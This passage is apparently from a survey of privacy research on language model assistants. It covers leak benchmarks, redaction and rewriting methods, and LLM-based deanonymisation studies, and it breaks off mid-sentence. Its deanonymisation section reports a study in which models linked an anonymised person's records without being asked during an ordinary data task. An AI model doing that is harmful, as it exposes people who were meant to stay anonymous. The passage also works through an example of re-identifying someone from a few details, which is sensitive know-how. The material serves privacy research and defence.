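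On PrivacyLens, the PrivacyChecker prompt reduced GPT-4o's leak rate from 33.1% to 8.3% and DeepSeek-R1's from 36.1% to 7.3%. Microsoft also built a live version of the test, in which OpenAI's o3 used working tools. With two tools, o3 leaked in 24.3% of cases under a general instruction to be discreet and in 6.7% with PrivacyChecker, a 72% reduction. The gain was smaller in more complicated tasks. With three tools, the rates were 28.6% and 16.7%, a 42% reduction.

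### Giving the check to a separate model

A model that can see the whole record while writing may repeat something it has just marked as private. *1-2-3 Check* (2025) therefore divides the work among three agents, each a model with its own instructions. According to *PrivAct* (2026), an extractor lists the events and details in the input, a checker classifies each as private or public, and an executor writes the answer from what the checker permits.

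If the checker passes on only the public details, the executor can't copy the private ones. In another version, the checker passes on everything and marks the private details, which also leaked less than a single model did. But in some cases the checker or the executor put private details back in. And if the checker wrongly removes a detail, such as the date of an appointment, the executor can't recover it.

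### Training the model to judge

Developers can also train the model itself. Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, used about 700 synthetic examples covering varied settings and norms. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scores well. *It Takes Two* (2026) gives the score in this method, known as CI-RL, as:

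reward = (allowed details included / all allowed details) − (disallowed details included / all disallowed details)

Suppose a task has four allowed details and five disallowed ones. An answer with three of the four and one of the five scores 0.75 − 0.20 = 0.55. An answer that includes none of the details or all of them scores 0, so the model gains nothing by refusing or by disclosing everything.

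Microsoft compared the trained models with the original models, and with the original models prompted to reason about which details to share before answering. Leak rates are percentages on PrivacyLens, and another model scored helpfulness from 0 to 3.

| Model | Leaks: original | With prompt | Trained | Helpfulness: original | With prompt | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 47.9 | 28.8 | 31.1 | 1.78 | 1.17 | 1.84 |
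| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.3 | 44.8 | 33.7 | 1.99 | 2.13 | 2.08 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 52.9 | 42.8 | 33.9 | 2.37 | 2.27 | 2.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2 | 21.3 | 18.5 | 1.05 | 1.29 | 1.18 |

The prompt greatly reduced Mistral's leaks but also lowered its helpfulness by a third. Training restored the lost helpfulness. With the Qwen models, training reduced leaks more than the prompt did. Neither method reduced Llama's leaks, though both made it slightly more helpful. Llama originally leaked the least and had the lowest helpfulness score, so perhaps it leaked less because it did less of the task.

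A single score doesn't show which detail in an answer was wrong, so *It Takes Two* uses more specific feedback. The model first writes out why each detail does or doesn't belong in the answer. One copy of the model then receives the reasons for including details, another receives the reasons for withholding them, and training moves the model towards answers that both copies rate as likely. For a small model, Qwen3-4B, the share of answers that passed on both inclusion and withholding rose from 26% to 57%, compared with 27% for CI-RL. When a bare list of allowed and disallowed details replaced the reasons, the share was 45%.

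The best of the seven models in that study scored 66%. Every model therefore leaked something or left out something necessary in at least a third of its answers, even though the tasks were synthetic and every detail had a clear label.

Later training can also undo a model's good judgment about disclosure. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that harmless-looking fine-tuning for helpfulness made models disclose private details unprompted, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own data should repeat the privacy tests afterwards.

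### Tests with a long memory

The early benchmarks typically had one secret to protect and one fact to share. An assistant with saved memory may know a hundred facts about its user, most of them irrelevant to any one task. Mireshghallah and colleagues at Meta built CIMemories to test models in this situation. They invented ten people with about 147 facts each, on subjects such as health, money, legal trouble and relationships. They gave a model all the facts about one person and asked it to write a message, such as a loan application to a bank officer. Each person had about 46 such tasks. A typical task needed about seven of the facts, and about 84 were clearly inappropriate to share.

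The benchmark has two scores. Completeness is the average share of the necessary facts that the message includes. Violation@5 is the share of facts that appear in at least one message where they don't belong when the model attempts every task five times. If a fact has a 5% chance of leaking in each attempt at a single task, it has about a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of leaking at least once in five attempts. GPT-5's score of 25% therefore means that a quarter of a person's facts leaked in at least one message, not that a quarter of its messages contained a leak. After one attempt at one task, the score was 0.1%, and after one attempt at each of 40 tasks it was 9.6%.

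| Model | Violation@5 | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

GPT-4o leaked the least and also left out the most. The models often chose the right subject but gave too much detail. When writing to a university's financial aid office, GPT-5 included 82% of the financial facts the office needed and 14% of those it didn't. In other messages, models gave a company's benefits coordinator the case number of a divorce and told an emergency room about a withheld bonus.

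When asked for more discretion, GPT-5 also left out necessary facts. *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that serve several users, found a similar trade-off. In one single-agent set-up, the strictest privacy instruction lowered violations from 10.3% to 2.1% but also lowered completeness from 86.1% to 74.1%. Reasoning before answering looks more promising. In CIMemories, the reasoning version of one Qwen model leaked less than the ordinary version, with almost no loss of completeness. Training also helped. In *It Takes Two*, a small Qwen model's violation rate after 48 tasks was about 26% without added training, 21% with CI-RL, and below 5% with the newer method.

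These scores depend on some debatable choices. GPT-5 wrote the labels for CIMemories while playing three personas with different attitudes to privacy, and the team kept only the labels on which all three agreed. The team also tested GPT-5 against these labels, which may favour it. The model that graded the answers counted a fact only if the message stated it in full, so hints and partial disclosures didn't count as leaks, and paraphrases of necessary facts may have counted as omissions. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that much of the released data lacks labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

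Workplace assistants have similar problems. In *CI-Work*, Fu, Qin and colleagues tested whether assistants with access to internal documents could pass on the essential content and withhold the sensitive content around it. Violation rates ranged from 15.8% to 50.9%. The models in the CIMemories table date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

### What to aim at when people disagree

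All these tests need a right answer, and sometimes there isn't one. Brynjólfsson and colleagues built a redaction benchmark that separates mandatory items from context-dependent ones, and asked 85 people to redact extracts from its documents. The participants agreed with the labels on 89.4% of the mandatory items and left 94.1% of the safe text alone. They masked 47.7% of the context-dependent items, where either choice was acceptable. Some participants masked nearly all of these items and others hardly any.

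Two participants who saw the same context-dependent item disagreed about whether to mask it 33% of the time, compared with 18% for mandatory items and 10% for safe text. If participants had masked context-dependent items at random at the same overall rate, pairs would have disagreed about half the time, so people did share some sense of which ones mattered. Some of the disagreement may come from missing information. The benchmark presents documents without the surrounding request or conversation, and participants may have imagined different recipients. Nissenbaum cites survey research in which people interpreted descriptions differently when a parameter was missing.

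A benchmark can leave out disputed cases, as CIMemories does, but a working assistant has to handle them. Following the majority is a poor rule when the split is close to even, because nearly half of people will think the result is wrong. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) makes fuller use of human judgment. It collected 3,516 annotations from 599 people on 1,350 samples and used their judgments and explanations to score a model's answers during training. Small models trained this way matched human norms better, but a hospital whose staff disagree would still have to decide which side to take.

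An organisation can write down the norm for recurring cases. A hospital might decide that ward names never go into outside mail, and a checker such as PrivacyChecker can apply that rule every time. In one-off cases, since nobody can take a detail back after the message is sent, the assistant can leave a doubtful one out of the draft and tell the user, who can put it back. But the user isn't always the right person to decide. If the detail is a friend's divorce, the friend has the most to lose, and the assistant can't ask them.

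### Has the theory become a checklist?

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, argue that computer scientists have adopted the five parameters of contextual integrity but ignored most of the rest of the theory. They examined nine works that apply it to language models, including ConfAIde and PrivacyLens. Most specified all five parameters, but only one defined privacy as appropriate flow. The others measured something else, such as leaks of sensitive data or breaches of regulations. None tested flows against actual social norms, and none assessed whether the norms were legitimate, as Nissenbaum's three-part comparison requires.

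The nine works used laws or survey answers in place of norms. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu object that photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate the stranger's privacy. Survey answers can instead make an appropriate disclosure look inappropriate. Many patients might prefer that their doctor never reported an infectious disease, yet the reporting serves the purposes of healthcare. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu also doubt the measurements, because a model's judgment of an information flow can change when someone rewords the question or reorders the possible answers. None of the works controlled for this. The two researchers suggest wording the question several ways and accepting only a judgment that most of the wordings produce.

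Some of the newer work is open to the same criticism. *It Takes Two* defines the allowed details as the smallest set sufficient for the task. This is data minimisation, which Nissenbaum explicitly distinguishes from her theory. Mentioning a new baby in an e-mail to a close colleague breaks no norm, but a model trained on that definition would learn to remove the mention because the e-mail would work without it.

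The critics accept that parts of the framework can be useful for checking compliance or gauging preferences, if researchers say that is what they are doing. Nissenbaum is more permissive than the criticism might suggest. She writes that people may accept some of her claims without the others, encourages developers to express rules in terms of the parameters, and treats surveys as evidence of what people expect. An assistant can't debate the purposes of healthcare before every e-mail, but the hospital can do so when it writes the rules, and a checklist may be enough for the assistant that applies them. The danger is that a developer skips the debate and has a model guess the norms.

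### The model can't see who is asking

Even a system that has good norms and applies them correctly needs true values for the parameters, and in a chat window the recipient can type anything. "I'm her doctor" looks the same whether the writer is her doctor or her former husband. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues more generally that no observer, human or computer, can judge appropriateness from the text of a conversation alone. Better reasoning won't solve this, because the model would be reasoning from a false premise.

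One approach is to identify the recipient outside the model. Nissenbaum notes that a hospital's access control system deals with a limited range of people and types of information. The login shows that a clerk is asking, and the hospital can look up Dr Okafor's address in its own directory instead of trusting the one in the e-mail. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) proposes a similar boundary for assistants with memory, to keep information cleared for one audience from reaching another, whichever model the assistant uses. Lying to the model can't make it disclose information it never received.

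A public chatbot has no such directory. Its developer can treat every recipient as a member of the public, which keeps a private person's address from a stalker but also from a relative with a good reason to ask. Even in the hospital, a login confirms the clerk's role but not their purpose. A clerk who is entitled to open Marta Lindqvist's record may be preparing a letter to her doctor, or may be a neighbour who is curious about her.

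## Can people still be identified after masking or rewriting?

Re-identification means working out who a text is about after its identifiers have been removed. Redaction should limit the damage when the wrong person reads a hospital letter, and replacing Marta Lindqvist's name with [PERSON_2] may be enough to hide her identity from a curious neighbour. But if the filter masks only names and dates, the letter still gives her ward and her disease, and a neighbour who knows that she went into hospital last week can tell that it is about her.

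### From a few details to a name

Suppose a chatbot summarises a complaint that a teacher sent to her employer, and a filter masks her name, school and town. The summary still shows that the writer is a woman in her fifties who teaches at a secondary school, has twins and plays in an amateur orchestra. Each of these quasi-identifiers fits many people. In an invented region with a million inhabitants, they combine like this:

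| Detail | Share of people it fits | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 1 in 2 | 500,000 |
| In her fifties | 14% | 70,000 |
| Teaches at a secondary school | 1 in 100 | 700 |
| Has twins | 1 in 50 | 14 |
| Plays in an amateur orchestra | 1 in 200 | 0.07 |

The last figure is the average number of people, besides the writer, who would fit all five details by chance, so the probability that anyone else fits is about 7%. The multiplication assumes that the details are unrelated, which is never quite true. If teachers are four times as likely as other people to play in an orchestra, the average rises to 0.28 and the probability to about 24%, but the writer is still probably the only person who fits.

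To name the only person who matches, someone needs outside sources, such as the orchestra's list of players and the staff pages of local schools. A woman who appears on both is a strong candidate. The last step is to check the guess against a detail not used in the search. If the complaint mentions a charity swim in May, and the local paper's report of the swim names the same woman, the guess is very likely right. Without that check, it could easily be wrong, because the orchestra may have left the real writer off its list and included another teacher.

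The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed long ago that postcode, date of birth and gender are enough to single out 87% of Americans (cited in Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026, *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*). Most people stayed anonymous anyway, because nobody would spend the hours of skilled work needed to read their writing and search for matches.

### What a model can guess from ordinary text

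Language models made it easier to infer personal details from what people write. For *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit profiles and spent about 112 hours labelling what the comments revealed about eight attributes, including age, income, location and place of birth. GPT-4, then the strongest model, matched the label on its first guess 85.5% of the time. In one example, a commuter complains about getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn", and the model guesses Melbourne, where drivers make these turns.

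The team then ran the comments through a commercial masking tool from Microsoft, set to remove locations, organisations, dates, ages and numbers. GPT-4 still guessed location correctly about 55% of the time, down from about 86%. Across the attributes they tested, masking reduced accuracy most when the writer had more or less stated the answer, by 41 percentage points, compared with less than eight points in the hardest cases. The researchers labelled the comments from their own reading, so a correct guess means that the model's answer matched that of a careful human reader, who could also be wrong.

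### Searching among thousands of people

An inferred age or city is only one row in the teacher's table. In early 2026, three research groups tested whether models could identify a specific person.

*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) used interviews in which 125 scientists described how they work with AI. Anthropic had published the interviews with some details redacted. A model found 24 interviews that mentioned published work, and a model with web search traced six of these to specific publications. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. If a paper has several authors, it is not certain which of them gave the interview, but some of the six publications were theses, which have only one author. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy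 safeguard".

Lermen and colleagues took 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. They removed names and links from the forum accounts, then had models summarise what each account revealed, compare likely matches, and either name one or abstain. With about 89,000 candidate accounts, the system found 45.1% of the matches at 99% precision, compared with 0.1% for an older statistical method.

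A much larger pool of candidates made people only somewhat harder to identify. At 90% precision, the system found 68.3% of the matches among 1,000 candidates and 55.2% among 89,000. The team projects about 45% among a million, though that is well beyond the range of its data. How much a person had written made a bigger difference. In another test, the team tried to match 9,781 Reddit users across film forums using only their opinions of films. At the same precision, the system found 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten.

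Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated a well-known attack on film ratings that Netflix had released without names. Given two slightly altered ratings, GPT-5 picked the right person's record out of 1,000 in 79.2% of cases, compared with 53.3% for Claude 4.5 and 56.0% to 60.2% for the original hand-built method. With eight ratings, both models and the original method were right at least 97% of the time, so the models' main advantage there is that nobody has to write the matching software.

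A second experiment by the same team is more relevant to assistants. They gave models two small tables, one of them anonymised, and asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Exactly one person appeared in both tables. Although nobody had asked the models to identify anyone, Claude 4.5 linked that person's records in 70% to 80% of cases, and GPT-5 did so in up to 25%. An assistant can therefore undo someone else's masking in its answer without anyone intending it. A privacy instruction cut these links to 7% for Claude and none for GPT-5, but made the analysis modestly worse.

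### Rewriting against a guesser

Masking leaves clues behind because a detector looks for items on a list. Rewriting can start instead from what a reader would guess. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, built a loop from two models:

1. The guessing model reads the text and infers the attributes that the user wants to hide, such as age, location and relationship status.
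2. The editing model receives the text and the guesses, and removes or blurs the clues behind them.
3. The guessing model reads only the new version and tries again.
4. The loop stops when the guesser can infer nothing more, or after a set number of rounds.

*AgentStealth* (2025), a system of this kind, gives an example that starts with a post about "travelling with my husband". The editor changes the husband to "a partner", but the guesser still infers that the writer is in a relationship, so a stricter edit removes the clue.

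On 426 Reddit profiles, GPT-4 correctly guessed 86.7% of the personal attributes from the original text and 66.3% after commercial masking. That fell to 45.3% after three rounds of guessing and rewriting, and to 41.6% after five. The rewriting depends on the guesses to work well, since five rounds without them protected people less than two rounds with them. Fifty volunteers rated the rewritten texts more readable than the masked ones, at 0.89 against 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1.

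A rate of 41.6% is less bad than it looks because the guesses that are still correct are often less dangerous. After three rounds of rewriting, GPT-4 still got 46.1% of countries right but only 1.3% of cities, compared with 24.6% of cities after masking. Knowing someone's country leaves millions of candidates. Some of the correct guesses also rely on stereotypes. For example, a post about shades of lipstick will suggest that the writer is a woman even if the editor removes every mention of the writer's sex.

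The loop's results depend on the quality of its models, and a stronger guesser may later find clues that the first one missed. *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) warns that on smaller models, which people can run on their own machines, the method is prone to "utility collapse", where the text loses most of its value. *GRASP* (2026) tries to fix this by training one model to edit, guess and judge whether the text has kept its meaning, and then improving its edits through reinforcement learning.

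The loop also depends on its list of eight attributes, which includes age and income. The list doesn't cover details such as an unusual laboratory method, which may be what identifies a scientist. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) first had a model with web search look for such details in each text. Their system, AURA, then runs the loop to find the risky passages, drafts several sets of replacements, and chooses among them with privacy as the first criterion.

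The test of AURA used 53 of Anthropic's interviews. A model with web search had already traced each one to a person or a small group. Three models then tried to identify the speaker from each treated version. The last column shows how many combinations of facts about the speaker and their views another model could still recover.

| Treatment | Speakers identified, out of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
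| Masking with Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instruction | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, short instruction | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Guess-and-edit loop | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, with details chosen for each text | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Random word replacement, strictest setting | 0 | 0.0% |

The detailed instruction protected fewer people than the short one, perhaps because it also specified what the model should preserve. Random word replacement has a mathematical privacy guarantee, but at this setting it made the text unusable. AURA did better than the plain loop on both measures, which suggests that much of the loop's editing changed details that didn't identify anyone.

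### RedacBench and the price of each round

Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026), in *RedacBench*, measured how much sensitive and harmless information survives different kinds of redaction. They used 514 texts, mostly e-mails from the energy company Enron and from Hillary Clinton's time as US secretary of state. They broke the texts into 8,053 propositions, which are small facts that a reader could infer, and marked the ones that violated any of 187 policies. One policy keeps instructors' names confidential, but many others protect business or state secrets, so the benchmark covers more than personal data. It has two scores:

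- security = sensitive propositions removed / all sensitive propositions
- utility = harmless propositions preserved / all harmless propositions

A redactor that removes six of a text's ten sensitive facts and keeps fifteen of its twenty harmless ones scores 60% on security and 75% on utility. A fact counts as removed only if a judging model can no longer infer it from the remaining text.

The team tested eleven models. All scores are percentages.

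| Model | Security: masking | One rewrite | Two rewrites | Utility: masking | One rewrite | Two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.9 | 72.3 | 77.1 | 80.2 | 48.7 | 45.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.8 | 63.4 | 80.9 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 37.6 |
| GPT-5-nano | 38.5 | 51.9 | 58.2 | 82.1 | 71.5 | 64.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.4 | 68.2 | 77.0 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 44.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.2 | 53.7 | 60.2 | 80.8 | 68.3 | 62.9 |
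| GPT-4.1-nano | 40.7 | 64.1 | 61.7 | 76.8 | 52.6 | 54.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.9 | 56.2 | 61.7 | 76.4 | 69.4 | 60.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 35.9 | 52.2 | 60.2 | 85.1 | 70.6 | 62.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.6 | 59.5 | 68.5 | 78.3 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 37.1 | 46.5 | 57.4 | 79.3 | 75.2 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 51.6 | 63.5 | 75.8 | 72.8 | 59.1 | 44.4 |

Using a stronger model to mask text barely improves security. GPT-5 and the much smaller GPT-5-nano have almost the same security score, and ten of the eleven models score between 35.9% and 44.6%. Presumably they all mask much the same words, and the remaining facts are spread across the rest of the text.

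In one of the Enron e-mails, a manager recommends a colleague for a bonus because she worked seven days a week for about two months while someone else was on leave. Masking hides her name but leaves these details, so anyone in the office would still recognise her. One rewrite reduces them to "additional responsibilities during a colleague's absence", which could describe almost anyone but is no longer much of a reason for a bonus.

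A second rewrite raised security for every model except GPT-4.1-nano. GPT-5-mini removed the most sensitive facts, 80.9%, but lost nearly two thirds of the harmless ones. Extra rounds can also make up for a weaker model, since GPT-4.1-mini after seven rounds slightly outperformed GPT-5 after two. People still redact better than the models. The researchers removed 62.8% of the sensitive facts by hand and kept 85.2% of the harmless ones, while no model that removed at least 60% of the sensitive facts kept more than 62.9% of the harmless ones.

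The percentages depend heavily on the judge, which was GPT-4.1-mini in the main test. When GPT-5 judged the same masked texts from GPT-4.1, security rose from 36.4% to 86.6% and utility fell from 82.0% to 36.8%. But the order was the same with all five judges tested, with each rewrite removing more of both kinds of fact.

Rewriting is also harder when the text arrives in pieces, as in a streamed chatbot answer. GPT-4.1-nano's security fell from 64.1% to 55.2% when it received the text one piece at a time, because a sentence that looks harmless can become revealing once a later one appears.

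### What a mask gives away

A label such as [DIAGNOSIS_1] reveals that the person has a diagnosis. Even a plain black bar may not hide this. Jeon and colleagues mention RedactBuster, a 2024 system that recognises the type of item removed from a document. A human reader can often infer the type from the item's position, since whatever follows "Dear" is almost certainly a name.

The length of a mask can further narrow down whose name it hides. Suppose a tool prints one asterisk per character, and a letter from a clinic with 40 doctors mentions "Dr *********". Perhaps four of them have nine-character surnames, and if the letter is about a skin complaint, only one of those four may be a dermatologist. Fixed-width masks hide the length of the name. With numbered labels, a reader who recognises [PERSON_2] in one sentence can follow that person through the rest of the document.

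Invented replacements can hide where the redactions are. If the detector misses one real name out of ten and replaces the other nine, only a reader who knows the person can tell which name is real.

### Why some harmless values need a mask too

Leaving something unmasked can also give information away. If a clinic masks only stigmatized diagnoses, its letters will show sprained ankles and hide HIV. Anyone who has seen a few of these letters will know roughly what kind of diagnosis has been masked.

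*The Right to Be Forgotten under Correlation* (Massny, Bitar and colleagues, 2026) works out the mathematics for a simple case, a chain of yes-or-no values in which each value depends on the one before it and one value must stay secret.

An invented hospital record shows the problem. Each day, the record says whether a patient was in the isolation unit, and Monday's entry is secret. One patient in ten was in isolation on Monday. Of those, 80% were still there on Tuesday, while 2% of the other patients had moved in. If the hospital masks only Monday's entry and Tuesday's says "isolation", the probability that the patient was in isolation on Monday is

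0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 82%

Before seeing Tuesday's entry, a reader would have said 10%. Masking the sensitive value alone has therefore protected very little.

Also masking Tuesday's entry whenever it says "isolation" doesn't help, because a blank on Tuesday can then only mean isolation, and the probability that the patient was in isolation on Monday is still 82%. The hospital also has to mask some of the harmless Tuesday entries at random, so that a blank doesn't always mean isolation. If it masks a fifth of them, a blank implies a 30% probability that the patient was in isolation on Monday. If it masks half, the probability is 16%. The probability returns to 10% only if the hospital masks every Tuesday entry.

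Massny and colleagues measure leakage by comparing how likely the published record would be under each possible secret value. They measure utility as the share of entries that stay visible, and derive the masking probabilities that keep the most entries visible for a given limit on leakage. Entries close to the secret one may all need to be masked, while distant ones can all stay visible. For entries in between, a hospital using these probabilities always masks the more revealing value and sometimes masks the other. Masking more entries early in the sequence can let the hospital show more entries later.

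Nobody knows these probabilities for an ordinary letter, so a hospital can't apply the formulas directly, but the reasoning still applies. Masking "HIV" does little if the letter also names the drugs that treat it. The hospital could also mask every diagnosis, even a sprained ankle, so that a mask no longer singles out patients with sensitive diagnoses.

### Do the tests exaggerate the risk?

The people in these tests were unusually easy to find. The 53 interviews in the AURA test came from a set of 1,250, so the original search had found a verifiable match for about 4%. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link a forum account to their professional profile probably didn't care much about anonymity, and they cite earlier work in which models struggled to identify people in anonymised court rulings. Ko and colleagues began with 1,916 ChatGPT sessions, picked 30 conversations that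 seemed relevant to privacy, and masked the identifiers. Their agent identified one person, who belonged to a group of at most 12 possible users. Ko and colleagues say their case studies can't establish how often this happens in practice.

Many of the tests also guarantee that the person is somewhere in the pool. A real searcher often doesn't know that, and precision suffers. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for it, which in simpler notation is

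precision = πc / (πc + πw + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of targets who are in the pool. The system names the right person for a share c of those targets and the wrong person for a share w. It also wrongly names someone for a share f of the targets who aren't in the pool. Suppose c is 40% and w and f are both 2%. Then 95% of the names are right if every target is in the pool, 67% if one in ten is, and 17% if one in a hundred is.

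A searcher can respond by naming people only when the match is very strong. Lermen and colleagues estimate that their system would still find 9% of matches at 90% precision if only one target in 10,000 had a match. That estimate seems fragile because it requires the system to wrongly name at most about one in a million people without a match, and the test included only 5,000 such people. If the true error rate were one in 5,000, a test of that size would show no errors more than a third of the time, but over 95% of the names would be wrong when only one target in 10,000 had a match.

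The tests probably overstate a stranger's chances of identifying someone from redacted chatbot answers. Most answers are much shorter than an interview or years of forum posts, and most people have less of their work online than scientists do. The risk grows if somebody publishes the text, because anyone can then try again later with a better model. Li points out that some of the scientists described unpublished papers, and those interviews would be easier to trace once the papers came out.

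The tests are much less informative about readers who already know the person. A colleague of the teacher who wrote the complaint only has to consider the school's staff, not a million people. If the school has 60 staff and only one has twins, that detail is enough to identify the teacher without a language model or the web.

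## How much does redaction reduce the quality of answers?

Redaction that hides people's identities well also removes details an answer may need. Redacting the prompt keeps those details from the model, while redacting the finished answer hides them only from the reader, after the model has used them. Most studies measure the effect of redacting prompts, and their results range from an improvement to a drop of more than half in a test score.

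### Why models do worse without the details

*On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 6,210 questions from eleven standard tests. Each model answered the original questions and a version with numbered labels in place of names, places and amounts. Software restored the original values in the answers before marking them. The weakest model's average score fell by 2.3 percentage points with the labels, and the score of the strongest, Qwen2.5-72B, fell by 6.9.

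Some errors came from missing facts. In one question, the euro rose from $1.36 to $1.40, but with both amounts masked, the model concluded that it had fallen. Sometimes a model comments on the redactions instead of answering properly. When labels covered three of the four options in a medical question, the model wrote that it couldn't verify its answer without knowing what the labels stood for.

After redaction, a model may also confuse one person with another. On a test of multi-step reasoning, GPT-4o mini scored 0.70 with numbered labels, 0.58 with unnumbered ones such as [CITY], and 0.52 when the same blank replaced every masked item. Telling the model that the text was anonymised made no consistent difference.

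The largest drop came on questions that a model must answer from retrieved documents, where GPT-4o mini's score fell from 0.80 to 0.32. These losses probably overstate how much masking personal data reduces quality, because the tool also masked much that wasn't personal, such as the Earth and the Sun in a question about eclipses. On a test of common misconceptions, four of the five models did better with labels, perhaps because familiar names prompt models to repeat those misconceptions.

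### One prompt in four styles

Suppose a user types this invented request. Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people who take warfarin, a blood thinner.

> Ruth Adler (71) takes warfarin. On Monday Tom Price (34) gave Ruth some of his ibuprofen. Write Tom a short message explaining the danger.

With a single label, it becomes:

> [REDACTED] ([REDACTED]) takes warfarin. On [REDACTED] [REDACTED] ([REDACTED]) gave [REDACTED] some of his ibuprofen. Write [REDACTED] a short message explaining the danger.

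The model can still recognise the dangerous combination, but it may address the message to the patient. Numbered labels prevent that:

> [PERSON_1] ([AGE_1]) takes warfarin. On [DATE_1] [PERSON_2] ([AGE_2]) gave [PERSON_1] some of his ibuprofen. Write [PERSON_2] a short message explaining the danger.

The ages are still missing, though, and bleeding on warfarin is more of a risk for older people. Realistic substitutes fill the gap with false information:

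> Joan Pike (26) takes warfarin. On Thursday Mark Hale (58) gave Joan some of his ibuprofen. Write Mark a short message explaining the danger.

This reads naturally and the model will write a fluent message, but for a patient of 26. Generalised wording keeps the age roughly right:

> A woman in her seventies takes warfarin. Earlier this week a younger man gave her some of his ibuprofen. Write him a short message explaining the danger.

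The advice should now suit Ruth. The user has to add the names by hand, because the answer contains no labels for software to replace.

Substitutes do best on measures of how closely a redacted prompt resembles the original. Across 1,123 prompts, *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) found a similarity of 94.85% with substitutes and 81.59% with labels such as [PERSON]. This is weak evidence about the quality of the answers, since a prompt that changed Ruth's age to 26 would also closely resemble the original, even if the answer depended on her age.

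### Putting the real values back

Reversible replacement, which would let the hospital keep Marta Lindqvist's name from the model's provider, works like this in Ruth's case:

1. A detector on the user's machine finds "Ruth Adler" and "Tom Price".
2. Software replaces them with [PERSON_1] and [PERSON_2], using the same label each time a person reappears.
3. It stores the key, a list of which label stands for whom, on the user's machine.
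4. The remote model receives the labelled prompt and writes a message to [PERSON_2].
5. The software finds the labels in the answer and puts the names back.

If the user then asks a follow-up question, the software must send the labelled version of the conversation. Otherwise the restored names go to the provider with the second message.

The last step depends on the model copying the labels accurately. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) tested this with synthetic contracts, letters and medical summaries, using two models small enough to run on a personal computer. In 760 English answers, the models altered 65 labels, for example by changing the brackets. The software, which Beskorovainyi also wrote, tolerates such changes and restored all but one label. An earlier version had failed whenever a model dropped a bracket. When given another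 tool's longer tags and its instructions, one of the models left the tags out of more than half its answers.

Russian was harder because names change their endings with their role in the sentence. The software restored 94.6% of name labels correctly, but about a quarter of the answers had at least one wrong name, often a plural such as "Kharitony" for Kharitonov. The models also invented labels. Some replies mentioned an [ORG_2] when the document named only one organisation, so the key had no name to replace it with.

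Errors with realistic substitutes can be harder to notice. If the model shortens "Ashley Wise" to "Ashley", the software has to recognise the first name alone, but replacing every "Ashley" would also change "Ashley County". Jathanna therefore searches for the full name first and looks for parts of it only if the full name never appears.

### When the value itself matters

When redaction replaces a value with a false one, a key can restore the original wherever the model repeats the replacement, but it can't correct reasoning based on the replacement. Dates are a clear example. *Veil-Then-Reveal* (Elmahallawy, Shaaban and Carroll, 2026) tested several ways of replacing dates in 97 documents that each contained two dates. The table shows how often, in percent, a small Llama model got each of three things right.

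| Dates in the prompt | Order of the dates | Past or future | Newly calculated date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 73.2 | 100 |
| Each replaced separately | 53.6 | 24.7 | 0 |
| All moved by the same number of days | 100 | 5.2 | 97.9 |
| All moved, along with today's date | 100 | 77.3 | 97.9 |

If the software moves every date forward by 100 days and the model calculates a deadline two weeks after one of them, the software can subtract 100 days to get the right deadline. If it replaces each date separately, it can't convert the new deadline. Moving today's date as well lets the model tell whether an appointment has already happened. But the method excludes shifts that preserve the weekday or season because they are easier to spot, so the model could still be wrong about whether a deadline falls on a Sunday.

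Places are harder to replace because a user who asks for an open pharmacy near home needs results for the real town. Jathanna's system recognises such requests and changes only the house number, by two to eight. The answer stays useful, but the provider learns the street. For sensitive subjects such as domestic violence, the system replaces the whole address. Someone looking for a nearby shelter could therefore get a list for the wrong city, and a wrong answer may do the most harm in such cases.

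Sex can matter in the same way. If a substitute name suggests the other sex, the model may use the wrong pronouns in a letter, and restoring the original name won't correct them. In a medical question, the substitute name could change which diagnoses the model considers.

### What LLM-Redactor measured

Agyemang and colleagues compared eight ways to protect a prompt from the provider:

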